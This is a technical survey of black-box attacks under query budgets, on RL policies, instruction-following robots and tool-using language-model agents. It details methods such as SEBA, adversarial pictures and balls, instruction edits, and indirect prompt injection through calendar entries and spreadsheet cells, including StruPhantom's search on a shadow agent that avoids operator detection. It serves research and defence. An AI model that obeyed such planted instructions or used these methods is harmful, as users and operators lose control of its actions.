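# Black-box attacks on AI agents and learned policies under a limited query budget

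## Black-box attacks, agents and the ways of counting queries

A black-box attack is a search for inputs that make an AI system fail, in which the attacker can use the system but cannot look inside it. The attacker tries an input, observes the output, and adjusts the input before trying again. A white-box attacker also has the system's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would shift the output most. Companies that offer a model only through a website or a programming interface keep both the weights and the gradients private. Anyone who deploys such a model needs to know how much protection this gives.

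Early research on black-box attacks dealt mostly with image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. The attacker tries perturbations, which are small, bounded changes such as slightly altered pixel values, until the label changes. Newer work targets agents, systems that act in several steps. The system under attack is called the victim.

### Two kinds of victim

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, the policy of a robot arm told to "pick up the cup" receives that instruction and the current image from a camera over the table, and outputs the arm's next movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who prints a natural-looking picture and lays it on the table within the camera's view. The attacker can put anything in the picture but cannot change the rest of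 the scene, the robot's state or the instruction. To design the picture, the attacker submits images and instructions to the policy and sees only the movements it predicts. If the attack works, then whenever the picture is in view, the arm stalls or makes another movement the attacker chose.

The other kind of victim is a language model that reads files and calls tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May, and the assistant reads the calendar entry to find out. If a stranger has written an instruction into that entry, the assistant may send an email that the user never asked for. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, plants instructions in content that a language-model agent will read while doing its user's task. The calendar example comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti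 and Tramèr, 2026). *StruPhantom* (Feng and Pan, 2025) showed that a spreadsheet from a public website can also carry such instructions.

These agents are vulnerable because they read trusted instructions and untrusted tool results as one continuous text, with only marker symbols between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, sometimes looks up reference material or reasons about a plan, and issues a tool call. The tool runs, its result is added to everything the model has read so far, and the loop starts again.

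### What the attacker gets to see

Black-box access means the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but not weights or gradients. A victim query is one input sent to the victim and one response observed. How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the victim returns.

An attacker learns the most from each query when the classifier returns a probability for every label. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) rates each candidate image by the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If a change to the image lowers this margin from 0.60 to 0.57, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the predicted label is the same. A classifier that returns only its chosen label would return "dog" both times, so the attacker couldn't tell that the change had helped.

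*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found a substitute for the missing probability when a classifier returns only a label. The method adds random noise to the candidate image many times and measures how well the desired label holds up, so each estimate takes many queries. In tests that steered an image towards a label fixed in advance, the median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only its top label with a probability, and 2.7 million when it returned the label alone. Query counts have since fallen at both ends of that range. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts strong attacks that use scores at dozens of queries and attacks that use only labels at thousands, which is still a gap of very roughly a hundredfold.

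Agents do not fit this scale neatly. A robot policy returns only its chosen action, but the action is a list of numbers, so an attacker can measure how close it is to the desired movement. Han and colleagues use the squared distance between the two as a score, which makes an action far more informative than a label alone. A language-model agent returns text and tool calls without a score, so Hofer and colleagues have a second language model grade each response from 1 to 10 for how far the agent seemed willing to follow the planted instruction. These grades are not very accurate. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that the grader passed had worked.

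Some attackers learn only whether the attack worked. Wang and colleagues counted 28 black-box papers among 37 on prompt injection, and the feedback in them ranges from full text or scores to a plain success signal. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test of defences, by default assumes what it calls the strictest black-box attacker and scores each candidate injection only by a pooled count. Attacks on policies can also use the task reward as feedback, which is the total points the victim collects over a run, for instance for distance walked or games won. An attacker can infer from a falling reward that the run went badly, but not which step went wrong. To use the reward at all, the attacker must first see the run and know or guess the scoring rule.

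### Why an agent is harder, and sometimes easier, to attack than a classifier

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it sees next, so errors build up. More steps help an attacker who only wants the task to fail, but make it harder to force a particular sequence of actions. If a perturbation has a 2% chance at each step of causing a mistake that ruins the task, and the steps are independent, the chance of ruin over 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But an attacker who needs five particular actions in a row, and can cause each with a probability of 80%, succeeds only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time.

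For the same reason, a single response is a poor measure of success. *SABER* (2026), an attack that edits a robot's instructions, judges the whole run by whether the robot fails at the task, takes needlessly many actions or breaks a constraint. Han and colleagues found that targeting a single camera frame was not enough, because the scene and the robot's position change during execution, so they fit one picture to many frames at once. An attack on a tool-calling agent often has to produce an exact action, such as sending an email with the right content to the right address, and a reply that only promises to send it is not a success. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat environments for testing agents, therefore checks the state of the environment after the run. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the victim does what the attacker wanted.

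An attacker targeting an agent also controls only part of the input, whereas one targeting an image classifier usually alters the whole image. For example, an attacker who plants text in a calendar entry controls neither the user's request nor the developer's instructions, and may not know what the request will be. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task and the files involved from one who knows only the general setting, such as an email assistant. The second attacker needs a universal attack, which is one input meant to work across many tasks or situations.

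### Searching without gradients

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives a formulation of the attacker's problem that is still useful: minimise ℓ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ρ and queries ≤ B. Here x is the original image, δ is the perturbation, ℓ is the victim's confidence in the correct answer, ρ is the largest perturbation allowed, and B is the query budget, the maximum number of times an attack may query the victim.

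A guessing game shows how a search can make progress under such a budget. An attacker must find a hidden string of ten binary digits, 1011001110. If the only reply to a guess is "right" or "wrong", no strategy beats trying the 1,024 possible strings in random order without repeats. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the average number of guesses for a set of size |S| as (|S| + 1)/2, which is about 512 here. Each "wrong" reply rules out only one string.

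If the reply is instead the number of correct digits, random search works well. The attacker changes one digit at random and keeps the change only if the score rises.

| Query | String tried | Correct digits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010101010 | 6 | starting point |
| 2 | 0011101010 (digit 4 changed) | 7 | keep |
| 3 | 0111101010 (digit 2 changed) | 6 | discard |
| 4 | 0011101110 (digit 8 changed) | 8 | keep |
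| 5 | 1011101110 (digit 1 changed) | 9 | keep |
| 6 | 1011100110 (digit 7 changed) | 8 | discard |
| 7 | 1011001110 (digit 5 changed) | 10 | found |

This was a lucky run. With four digits wrong, the chance of picking one of them is 4 in 10, then 3 in 10 after the first is corrected, and so on, so the attacker needs about 21 more queries on average. An attacker who never tries the same position twice needs at most 11 queries in total. Doubling the string to 20 digits raises that maximum to 21, while guessing the whole string with only right-or-wrong replies would take more than half a million queries on average.

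Attacks on images follow the same scheme. Andriushchenko and colleagues change the colour of a randomly placed square within the permitted bound and keep the change if the margin shrinks. Guo and colleagues pick a direction in the space of images, try adding it to the image, and try subtracting it if that fails. They never reuse a direction.

Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, varies and combines them, and keeps the ones that score best. In the same game, the population might be A = 1011110010 (6 correct), B = 0010001100 (7), C = 0101100111 (4) and D = 1100011000 (4). Scoring these candidates takes four queries.

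- **Selection:** better candidates are likelier to become parents. Say that the draw picks A and B.
- **Crossover:** the child takes its first five digits from A and its last five from B, giving 1011101100.
- **Mutation:** a random change turns the child's fifth digit from 1 to 0. The result, 1011001100, scores 9, better than either parent.

The same procedure produces two more children, 0010010010, which scores 5, and 0010000110, which scores 7. B, the best of the old population, stays in the new one unchanged, so the best score cannot fall. After seven queries, the best candidate has nine correct digits. If the next round joins its first eight digits to the last two of 0010000110, the eighth query tests a string with all ten digits correct.

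*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this procedure to images. Each child image takes each pixel value from one of its two parents, mutation adds random noise, and a final step clips the result to keep the perturbation within the permitted limit.

In the digit game a population has no real advantage, since every wrong digit can be fixed by itself. A population can help when no single change improves the score. Doerr discusses a variant in which the score drops to zero just short of the solution. Changing one digit at a time then fails, and there are proofs that crossover shortens the search. In text, changing random letters mostly produces nonsense, so attackers of language-model agents use an attacker model, a language model that writes and revises candidate inputs. In Feng and Pan's version, crossover means asking the model to merge several candidate texts into one.

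### Five things that papers call queries

Published attacks differ in what they count, and a low number in one column can hide a high one in another.

| Quantity | One unit | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim queries during the search | One candidate sent to the victim, one response observed, while the attacker is still developing the attack | The victim's operator |
| Victim queries during the attack itself | One trial input sent while the victim is at work, to tailor the perturbation to the moment | The victim's operator |
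| Environment steps | One action carried out in the real or simulated world, with its result observed | Bystanders in the real world; nobody in a private simulator |
| Calls to a shadow agent | One input sent to a copy or stand-in for the victim that the attacker has built | Nobody on the attacker's own machine; the provider if the underlying model is a hosted one |
| Calls to an attacker model | One request to write or revise a candidate | The provider of that model, if someone else hosts it |

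The distinction between queries made while preparing an attack and queries made during it matters most for policies. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 environment steps in preparation, and no victim queries during the attack. In the same comparison, Guo and colleagues' method used 400 victim queries for each action the victim took. For that method to work live on a robot that acts ten times a second, the robot would have to process 4,000 trial images a second.

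Using a shadow agent lets an attacker search for attacks without the operator seeing the queries. This weakens stateful detection, in which an operator spots an attack from the pattern of many queries instead of from any single one. However, the attacker then depends on transfer, which means that an attack found on one system also works on another.

One step of an algorithm can also take more than one query. Guo and colleagues' method averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, because it sometimes has to try both directions. Each update in Han and colleagues' attack tests a batch of candidate pictures and pastes each one into a batch of camera frames, so the number of queries per update is the product of the two batch sizes. Hofer and colleagues' search starts from three branches. At each of five levels, it writes three variants per branch and keeps at most eight. Read literally, those settings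 allow 9 + 4 × 24 = 105 candidates per run. Each candidate needs an attacker-model call, at least one response from the victim and a grade from a third model, and the researchers made four runs per task. Early stopping often reduces the total.

Even a correct count of victim queries is a poor measure of the work an attack takes. In the theory that Doerr surveys, computation between queries isn't counted by convention, and some problems that would take exponential time to solve need only a modest number of queries. When *SecPO* (2026) compared its own defence with an older one on the same model, the mean number of victim queries per successful attack roughly doubled, from 109 to 227, while the mean cost rose almost sixfold, from $5.92 to $34.90. *AutoPI* (2026) measured 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt for its own attacker and 14.4 seconds for a rival on the same benchmark. Queries to the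 same victim can also differ in cost, although *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that existing label-only attacks assume they don't.

Huang and colleagues, and Feng and Pan, report successful attacks that did not use the victims' weights or gradients. These results support the view that keeping a model closed does little to protect it. Hofer and colleagues, however, found that attacks built on small open models almost always fail against OpenAI's GPT-5, and took this to suggest that "black-box access to the target remains a meaningful barrier for attackers".

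## The case that closed access protects little: policies that act on images

Some of the strongest evidence that keeping a model closed protects little comes from visual reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that earn more reward. A visual policy sees only images, such as frames of a video game or a camera's view of a simulated robot. An attacker without access to the policy's weights or gradients can train a program that wrecks its performance while changing each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of its range. Once trained, the program doesn't need to query the policy again. In the published comparison, it also reduced the performance of simulated robots more than attacks that used the policy's gradients.

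### Searching one image at a time

Early black-box attacks started a new search for every image. SimBA (Guo et al.) and Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al.) both try random changes to the image and keep the ones that help the attack. The number of queries they need depends heavily on which changes they try.

SimBA can change single pixels or add smooth waves of brightness across the whole image. Guo and colleagues tested random pixels and waves, and found that adding or subtracting the change lowered the classifier's confidence for 73% of the pixels and 98% of the waves. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, the median attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves, although waves failed on a few images where pixel changes eventually succeeded.

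SimBA's directions are at right angles to one another, so T accepted steps of size ε give a perturbation of length √T·ε. With the SimBA paper's step size of 0.2, 400 accepted steps give a length of 4, close to the measured average. Larger steps save queries but make the change easier to see. SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores only for its top labels. It removed the original top three labels from about 70% of 50 test images within 5,000 calls per image.

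Square Attack first covers the image with vertical stripes and then recolours squares, starting with large ones. It keeps nearly every pixel shifted by the full permitted amount, up or down. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, on one classifier, solid squares took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels took 339. Their explanation is that the networks they attacked process an image through small square windows, and a solid square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape of the same area. Across three classifiers, the attack's average ranged from 31 to 197 queries. On one of them the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

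An agent sees a new image at every step, so an attacker needs new queries throughout a run. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) began with the textbook way to estimate a gradient, which nudges each input value up and then down and so takes 2d queries for an image with d values. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 3 × 84 × 84 = 21,168 values, so one estimate would take 42,336 queries. To reduce this number, they tested a random sample of pixels and then only the neighbours of those that had a large effect. They also reused one frame's perturbation on the similar frames that followed.

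Other attackers reduced the number of pixels and frames they changed. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) tested four trained policies on six Atari games. The attacker could see the probability of each action. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input significantly degraded all four policies. One policy, trained with an early method called DQN, failed completely when the attacker changed only 1% of the frames.

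### Attackers that learn

An attacker can avoid searching again at every frame by learning a general rule for how to alter images. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Later papers call this attack OPTIMAL. The attacker observes what the victim is about to see, chooses a perturbation, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. If the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang and Chen showed that this problem has an optimal solution, which leaves the victim with the lowest reward that any permitted perturbation could cause.

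This approach also takes account of later consequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* that attacks which use gradients to force one wrong action may not produce the lowest total reward. For example, a swerve on an empty road does little harm, but the same swerve beside a lorry causes a crash that ends the trip. An attacker that learns from total reward can learn to wait until the car is beside a lorry before forcing the swerve.

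OPTIMAL works well when the victim observes a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, but attacking a victim that observes images is much harder. For a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, the attacker must choose 21,168 numbers at every step, and it learns by varying them at random and observing the reward. Most random changes to that many numbers have almost no effect. For an observation of d numbers, the overlap between a random direction and the most damaging one is about 0.8/√d on average, which is 0.18 for 20 numbers and 0.0055 for the image. The reward's normal fluctuations do not shrink in proportion, so they hide the effect of the attacker's changes.

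Square Attack searches over the same number of pixels, but its square perturbations are designed using knowledge of how image networks work, and it can try the same image repeatedly, with an immediate score for each attempt. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has to move on to the next frame, and the effect of a perturbation may appear only many steps later.

In 2022 Sun and colleagues addressed this with PA-AD, which splits the task in two. One part, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a target action for the victim, which is only a few numbers. The other calculates the pixel changes that produce this action, but it needs the victim's gradients to do so. Chen and colleagues use a similar split but avoid needing the victim's gradients by training a shadow agent to imitate its observed behaviour and computing gradients on this copy.

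### How SEBA works

SEBA, which Huang and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, trains a network to predict how much reward the victim will collect. It then uses that network's gradients to learn which images lead to low reward, rather than using the victim's gradients or exploring pixel changes by reinforcement learning.

A second network, the generator G, produces the perturbation. For an image s with pixel values between 0 and 1, the victim receives

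s′ = clip(s + δ, 0, 1), where δ = clip(G(s), −ε, ε).

The clip operation limits values to the stated range. Huang and colleagues set ε to 8/255, the 3% mentioned above. They train G to minimise the victim's expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

**The shadow critic.** The predicting network, Q, estimates how much reward the victim will still collect after seeing the image s′ and taking action a. To train it, the attacker lets the victim act on perturbed images and records each reward r and the next perturbed image s″. The training target for Q(s′, a) is

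y = r + γ · E[Q(s″, a″)],

where a″ is the victim's action on s″. Training reduces ½(Q(s′, a) − y)². Suppose that γ is 0.99, the victim earns 0.8 now, and the critic values the next situation at 40. The target is then 0.8 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.4. If the critic had predicted 50, training pulls the prediction down.

Because the critic belongs to the attacker, the attacker can compute gradients through it. One backward pass shows how each of the 21,168 values affects the predicted reward, so the attacker doesn't need to test them separately on the victim. The critic must be trained on perturbed images. If it were trained only on clean ones, its predictions for perturbed images would be extrapolations, and the generator would learn from them.

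**The generator and the discriminator.** A third network, the discriminator D, tries to tell clean images from perturbed ones. It outputs the probability that an image is clean, and training minimises

−[log D(s) + log(1 − D(s′))], averaged over a batch of images.

The generator minimises

−log D(s′) + λ·Q(s′, a), averaged in the same way, with λ = 1.

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the perturbed image as clean, and the second is small when the critic predicts little reward. One later equation in the paper gives the critic term the opposite sign, which would train the generator to help the victim. The form above fits the stated aim. The victim only has to supply the action a.

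SEBA alternates between training its critic and training its generator and discriminator, because the generator and critic depend on each other and training both at once is often unstable. It trains the critic for 5,000 steps with the other two fixed, then trains those two for 5,000 steps with the critic fixed. It repeats this cycle 20 times.

Running the real environment is slow, so SEBA also learns a world model that imitates it. The model turns an image into a short code, predicts the next code and reward from past codes and actions, and turns the predicted code back into an image. Its training penalises errors in the codes and predicted rewards. For every real step, SEBA generates four simulated steps with the model and uses them to train the other networks. Further real steps keep the model from drifting away from the real environment.

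The world model imitates the environment but not the victim, so SEBA still has to query the actual victim with each imagined image to see how it would act.

### What SEBA achieved

Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on five control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The victims learned to walk, run, reach or stand from images alone. They also tested MAD, an attack that uses the victim's gradients to push its action as far as possible from the one it would have taken. All the attacks had the same limit on pixel changes.

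| | No attack | MAD (uses gradients) | PA-AD (uses gradients) | SimBA | Square Attack | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 147 | 52 | 183 | 272 | 1.6 |
| Reward, Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 324 | 69 | 752 | 631 | 36 |
| Reward, Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 186 | 33 | 258 | 326 | 17 |
| Reward, Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 45 | 2.7 | 871 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Reward, Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 25 | 4.9 | 652 | 332 | 1.3 |
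| Environment steps in training | – | – | 4 million | – | – | 4 million | 160,000 |
| Victim queries in training | – | – | 4 million | – | – | 4 million | 800,000 |
| Victim queries per action during the attack | – | 11 | 0 | 400 | 202 | 0 | 0 |

OPTIMAL used five times as many victim queries as SEBA and 25 times as many environment steps, yet the walker kept two-thirds of its reward under OPTIMAL's attack. This fits the explanation that reinforcement learning explores thousands of pixel values inefficiently. SimBA did much better than OPTIMAL and came fairly close to SEBA on most tasks, but it needed 400 queries per action.

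SEBA's results show that an attacker without the weights can nearly eliminate the victim's reward on some of these tasks, which leaves little for gradients to add there. SEBA's lead over MAD does not show that gradients are useless to an attacker, because MAD changes each of the victim's actions as much as it can, regardless of which changes would most reduce its later reward. An attacker with the weights could also run SEBA and add gradients to it.

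PA-AD accounts for later consequences and uses gradients, so its weak results are more surprising. Earlier image-based work had applied it only to Atari games, where the victim chooses from a short list of actions, and Huang and colleagues had to adapt it for continuous control. In their Atari tests, PA-AD was stronger than SEBA.

| Atari game | No attack | OPTIMAL | SEBA | PA-AD (uses gradients) |
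|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 3 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 7,400 | 982 | 443 |

The difference is clearest in Pong, where the score is the victim's points minus the opponent's. SEBA left the victim winning narrowly, while PA-AD made it lose every point. Here closed access did protect the victim from the strongest attack available. On the Atari games, SEBA used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 victim queries, while PA-AD and OPTIMAL each used 2 million steps and 2 million queries.

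Huang and colleagues also removed parts of SEBA one at a time. Training the critic on clean images weakened the attack on every task, and on Walker Walk the victim's reward rose from 36 to 118. Removing the discriminator changed the damage much less, but it made the altered images easier to tell from clean ones. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images rose from 62 to 97.

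Without the world model, the damage stayed about the same and environment steps rose from 160,000 to 800,000, but victim queries stayed at 800,000. This is because the world model adds four imagined steps for each of the 160,000 real ones, and the victim has to respond to all of them. The world model therefore helps an attacker who needs to run the environment less, but not one whose victim is behind a service that charges for queries or limits them.

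SEBA can also steer a victim towards a chosen movement. Huang and colleagues tried to keep one number in the victim's action within a window 0.2 wide, out of a possible range of −1 to 1. They succeeded on 91% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 37% to 77% for a standard gradient-based attack. They do not report how often the number fell within the window without an attack, so the true effect is smaller than these percentages suggest. Controlling one number is also much easier than controlling a whole movement.

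### What the attacker needs

The main criticism of this evidence is that a "black-box" attack can still require a great deal of access. A SEBA attacker must let the victim act in an environment for 160,000 steps, observe the reward at each step, and get the victim to respond to images that no camera took. During the attack, the attacker must also alter every camera frame before the policy receives it.

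Obtaining rewards is probably the smallest of these obstacles. Simulators report them automatically, whereas a working robot usually gives an outsider no reward signal. But SEBA's formulas work with any number that the attacker wants to reduce. An attacker who can see whether a robot drops its load can turn that into a score, although a rare event gives the critic less to learn from than a reward at every step.

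An attacker's query access depends on how the victim agent is sold. Pan and colleagues name two realistic cases, in which a company either ships customers a copy of the agent to run or offers it as an online service. The claim that closed access protects little is strongest in the first case, because a customer with a copy can make 800,000 queries in private. An online service would receive all of those queries, many of them on nearly identical images, and its operator might notice. A robot whose camera is wired directly to its controller may not accept outside images at all.

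The need for a simulator is a larger obstacle. In MuJoCo and Atari, the attacker can train in the victim's own environment. Someone attacking a warehouse robot would have to build a good simulator or use a real robot, and whether training is worthwhile compared with searching image by image depends largely on how long that takes.

Altering every frame is the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could perturb what an agent sees by putting a patch on its camera. But a fixed patch cannot reproduce SEBA's perturbations, because the generator calculates a new one for each frame. An attacker who controls the video link could alter each frame, but could also freeze or replace the picture. SEBA's advantage is that anyone watching the video would see an almost normal scene.

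The victim policies on the MuJoCo tasks had also learned by an ordinary method that did not prepare them for attacks. Zhang and Chen prepare policies for attacks by alternating between training the policy and training an attacker. In their tests on continuous-control tasks, the resulting policies held up better under strong attacks than earlier policies did.

### Robots that follow instructions

Black-box attacks from 2026 don't need to alter every frame. They target vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that act on a camera image and a written instruction. Han and colleagues put a printed picture in the camera's view. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball. *SABER* edits the instruction and leaves the scene unchanged.

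| | Han and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *SABER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | A picture on the table | A ball of 3 cm radius near the robot | The words of the instruction |
| What the attacker sees during the search | The movements that the policy predicts | The arm's path, and whether the task succeeded | Success, length of the run, and broken constraints such as collisions |
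| Size of the search | At least 204,800 queries per picture, on recorded frames | 1,000 perturbed runs for each pairing of model and task | 28 training tasks with 8 episodes each; total number of runs not stated |
| Test on a physical robot | One task, no success rate | Five tasks | None |

These attacks don't use the victim's gradients, but the researchers all controlled the victim policies and ran them as often as they liked. None of the researchers attacked a commercial robot whose maker withholds the weights.

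#### Editing the instruction

The attacker in *SABER* is a small language model that edits a robot's instructions. It can change letters, replace words or add clauses, up to 200 characters in all. The researchers trained it by running the edited instructions on one robot policy and rewarding edits that caused failures. They then tested it on 12 new tasks, using that policy and five others. On average, the success rate fell from 94% to 73%.

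Training added little to this result. An untrained GPT-5 mini with the same editing tools lowered the success rate by 14.5 percentage points, and the trained attacker lowered it by 16.7 in the same comparison. The trained attacker's main advantage was that it changed fewer than half as many characters.

It is also unclear how many of the failures were errors by the robot. The permitted edits include swapping an object's attributes. If an attacker changes "red mug" to "blue mug" and the robot picks up the blue one, the robot has failed the original task but followed the instruction it received. The effect was by far the largest, at 49 percentage points, on a group of tasks that differ mainly in the goal the instruction sets. It was about 9 points on the two groups that mostly test whether the robot can recognise places and objects. An attacker with this much control over the instruction might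 also do more harm by writing a different one.

#### A printed picture

Han and colleagues search with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They add noise to an ordinary picture and let the generator remove it. At each step, they nudge the picture towards one that makes the robot's predicted movement match the movement they want. The generator keeps the picture looking natural.

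To find the right nudge without gradients, they create K noisy variants and paste each one into recorded camera frames. The squared distance between the predicted and desired movements gives variant k a loss Lₖ. The nudge is then the opposite of

g = (1/K) · Σ (Lₖ − b) · c · εₖ,

where εₖ is the noise in variant k, b is a reference loss, and c depends on how noisy the picture still is. Noise that made the loss worse than b pushes the picture away from itself, and noise that made it better pulls the picture closer.

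With K at 2,048 and 100 updates, the total is 204,800 queries. If 2,048 is the number of variants, the victim must respond many more times than that, because each variant needs a response for every frame in the batch. With batches of 16, the size the researchers used when timing the attack, a picture would need about 3.3 million responses. However, recorded frames are enough for the search, so it does not need rewards or a running simulator.

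Han and colleagues count every failed run as a success for the attack, including runs that would have failed anyway. OpenVLA, an open robot policy, failed 23.5% of simulated tasks with no picture in view, 39.5% with a harmless picture, and 86% with the attack picture. Having a picture in view therefore explains part of the increase, but the attack picture added 46.5 percentage points over the harmless one. It also gave the attacker considerable control over the robot, which made the movement the attacker wanted in 67% of steps, compared with 25% without the picture.

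A second policy, π0-FAST, failed 100% of tasks under attack and 20.8% with a harmless picture. When Han and colleagues tried UPA-RFAS, a rival attack that builds its picture on another model and relies on transfer, the policy failed only 26% of the time. Almost all of the difference here came from being able to query the policy under attack. This supports the view that withholding weights protects little, but it also suggests that withholding query access could protect a good deal.

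The paper also reports a result of 79.3% under the heading "physical". For that test, the researchers made the picture with a model trained on data from real robots but measured failures on the same simulated tasks. Their test with an actual robot used one task, placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed picture came into view, carried on when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. The demonstration is striking, but Han and colleagues don't give a success rate or say whether the picture came from the black-box search or the gradient-based version.

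#### A patterned ball

Yang and colleagues provide the more substantial physical test. Their pattern has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, so nudging each one up and down would take 98,304 runs for a single gradient estimate. They change all the values at once instead. Each value moves up or down at random by a small amount c, and a second test uses exactly the opposite changes. If Δ is the list of random signs and P the pattern, the estimated gradient is

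[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c × Δ.

Each estimate takes only two runs, whatever the size of the pattern. It is very noisy, because it uses a single difference in loss for every value in the pattern, but the errors tend to cancel over many rounds. The loss L combines task failure, the arm's deviation from its normal path, and sudden changes of direction, with a small term that keeps the pattern smooth.

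Yang and colleagues ran 500 rounds for each pairing of two robot policies with 13 simulated tasks. Each round had two perturbed runs, for a total of up to 26,000, plus unperturbed runs for comparison. The optimisation took about a week on one high-end GPU and produced a single ball for all the tasks and both policies. The ball lowered success rates by 31 to 40 percentage points on average. In cluttered scenes with changing light, success fell from about one-third to about 2%. When only one of the robot's three cameras could see the ball, success still fell by 14 to 19 points.

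The researchers then printed the ball and placed it near a physical two-armed robot. Over five tasks, one policy's success rate fell from 43% to 18%, and the other's from 60% to 28%. The drop was about 82% as large as in simulation, so most of the effect persisted despite differences in lighting, printing and cameras. Once the ball was made, the attacker did not need to touch the robot, its software or its video link.

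Yang and colleagues compared success with the patterned ball to success with no ball, but not to success with an ordinary ball. Han and colleagues' harmless picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points, so some of the drop in success on the physical robot may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

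## The case that closed access protects little: agents that read tables and tool outputs

Language-model agents give a black-box attacker more freedom than robots do. A perturbation to a camera image has to stay small, and a printed picture has to work under changing light. Text planted in a spreadsheet or on a web page reaches the agent as the attacker wrote it and can run to several sentences. The attacker has to find wording that the agent will obey, and since 2025 several research groups have used other language models to search for it. The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on which model the agent runs on.

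### How a table cell carries an instruction

In Feng and Pan's scenario, a user downloads a dataset that the attacker has uploaded to a public website and asks an agent to analyse it. A text cell meant for a passenger's cabin number can hold any text, including a paragraph addressed to the agent. The program that loads the file treats this paragraph as data. The danger comes when the agent converts cells to text and gives them to the language model along with the user's question.

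If the planted paragraph lands in a column of ages, the program may no longer recognise the column as numbers, and the analysis can fail before the model reads anything. For agents that load the file as a table, Feng and Pan therefore planted text only in cells that already held text, chosen at random below the header row. Their test file was a public *Titanic* passenger list with 891 rows and 12 columns.

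Whether the planted text reaches the model depends on how the agent handles tables. A data-frame agent loads the file into a table in memory, selects rows and columns with a query, and gives the result to the model. If the user asks for the average age of first-class passengers, the result may be a single number, without the planted text. If the user asks about everyone who boarded at Southampton, the result can include a planted cell from one of those rows.

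A vector-database agent converts table entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and gives the model only the entries closest to it. A planted entry reaches the model if it resembles the question, so an attacker who can't choose the question can word the entry like one the user is likely to ask.

### How StruPhantom searches

StruPhantom, Feng and Pan's attack from April 2025, starts with eight hand-written texts for each of three goals. The goals are to make the agent recommend a website the attacker names, output a fixed sentence, or run a short piece of Python code that adds two numbers. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, including a website that doesn't exist.

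The search runs on a shadow agent that uses Alibaba's Qwen-turbo model and writes out its reasoning before each action. Wang and colleagues surveyed 37 attack papers, of which 14 use automated search and only one, on table-reading agents, relies on a shadow agent.

StruPhantom arranges its candidates in a tree and searches it in rounds. Each node is a whole set of texts, and the root is the original set of eight. Each branch leads from a set to a changed version of it.

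1. The search selects the most promising set at the end of a branch, using a formula that balances past success against how little the search has tried the set.
2. An attacker model applies one of five kinds of mutation, chosen at random. It writes a new version with the same meaning, merges several texts, adds detail, shortens the text, or rephrases it with different words and sentence structures. It must leave essential parts, such as the website's address, unchanged.
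3. Another model checks whether the new text still serves the attacker's goal. If the text has drifted off topic, the search discards it and mutates again.
4. The search plants the text in a file, runs the shadow agent on it several times, and records how often the attack works.
5. If the success rate is below a threshold, an attacker model reads the shadow agent's reasoning and revises the text. The search keeps the revision only if it does better.
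6. The new text replaces the worst one in the set.
7. The search measures the average success rate of the whole set and updates the record of every node on the path back to the root.

The search ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if even the worst text in the set reaches the target success rate.

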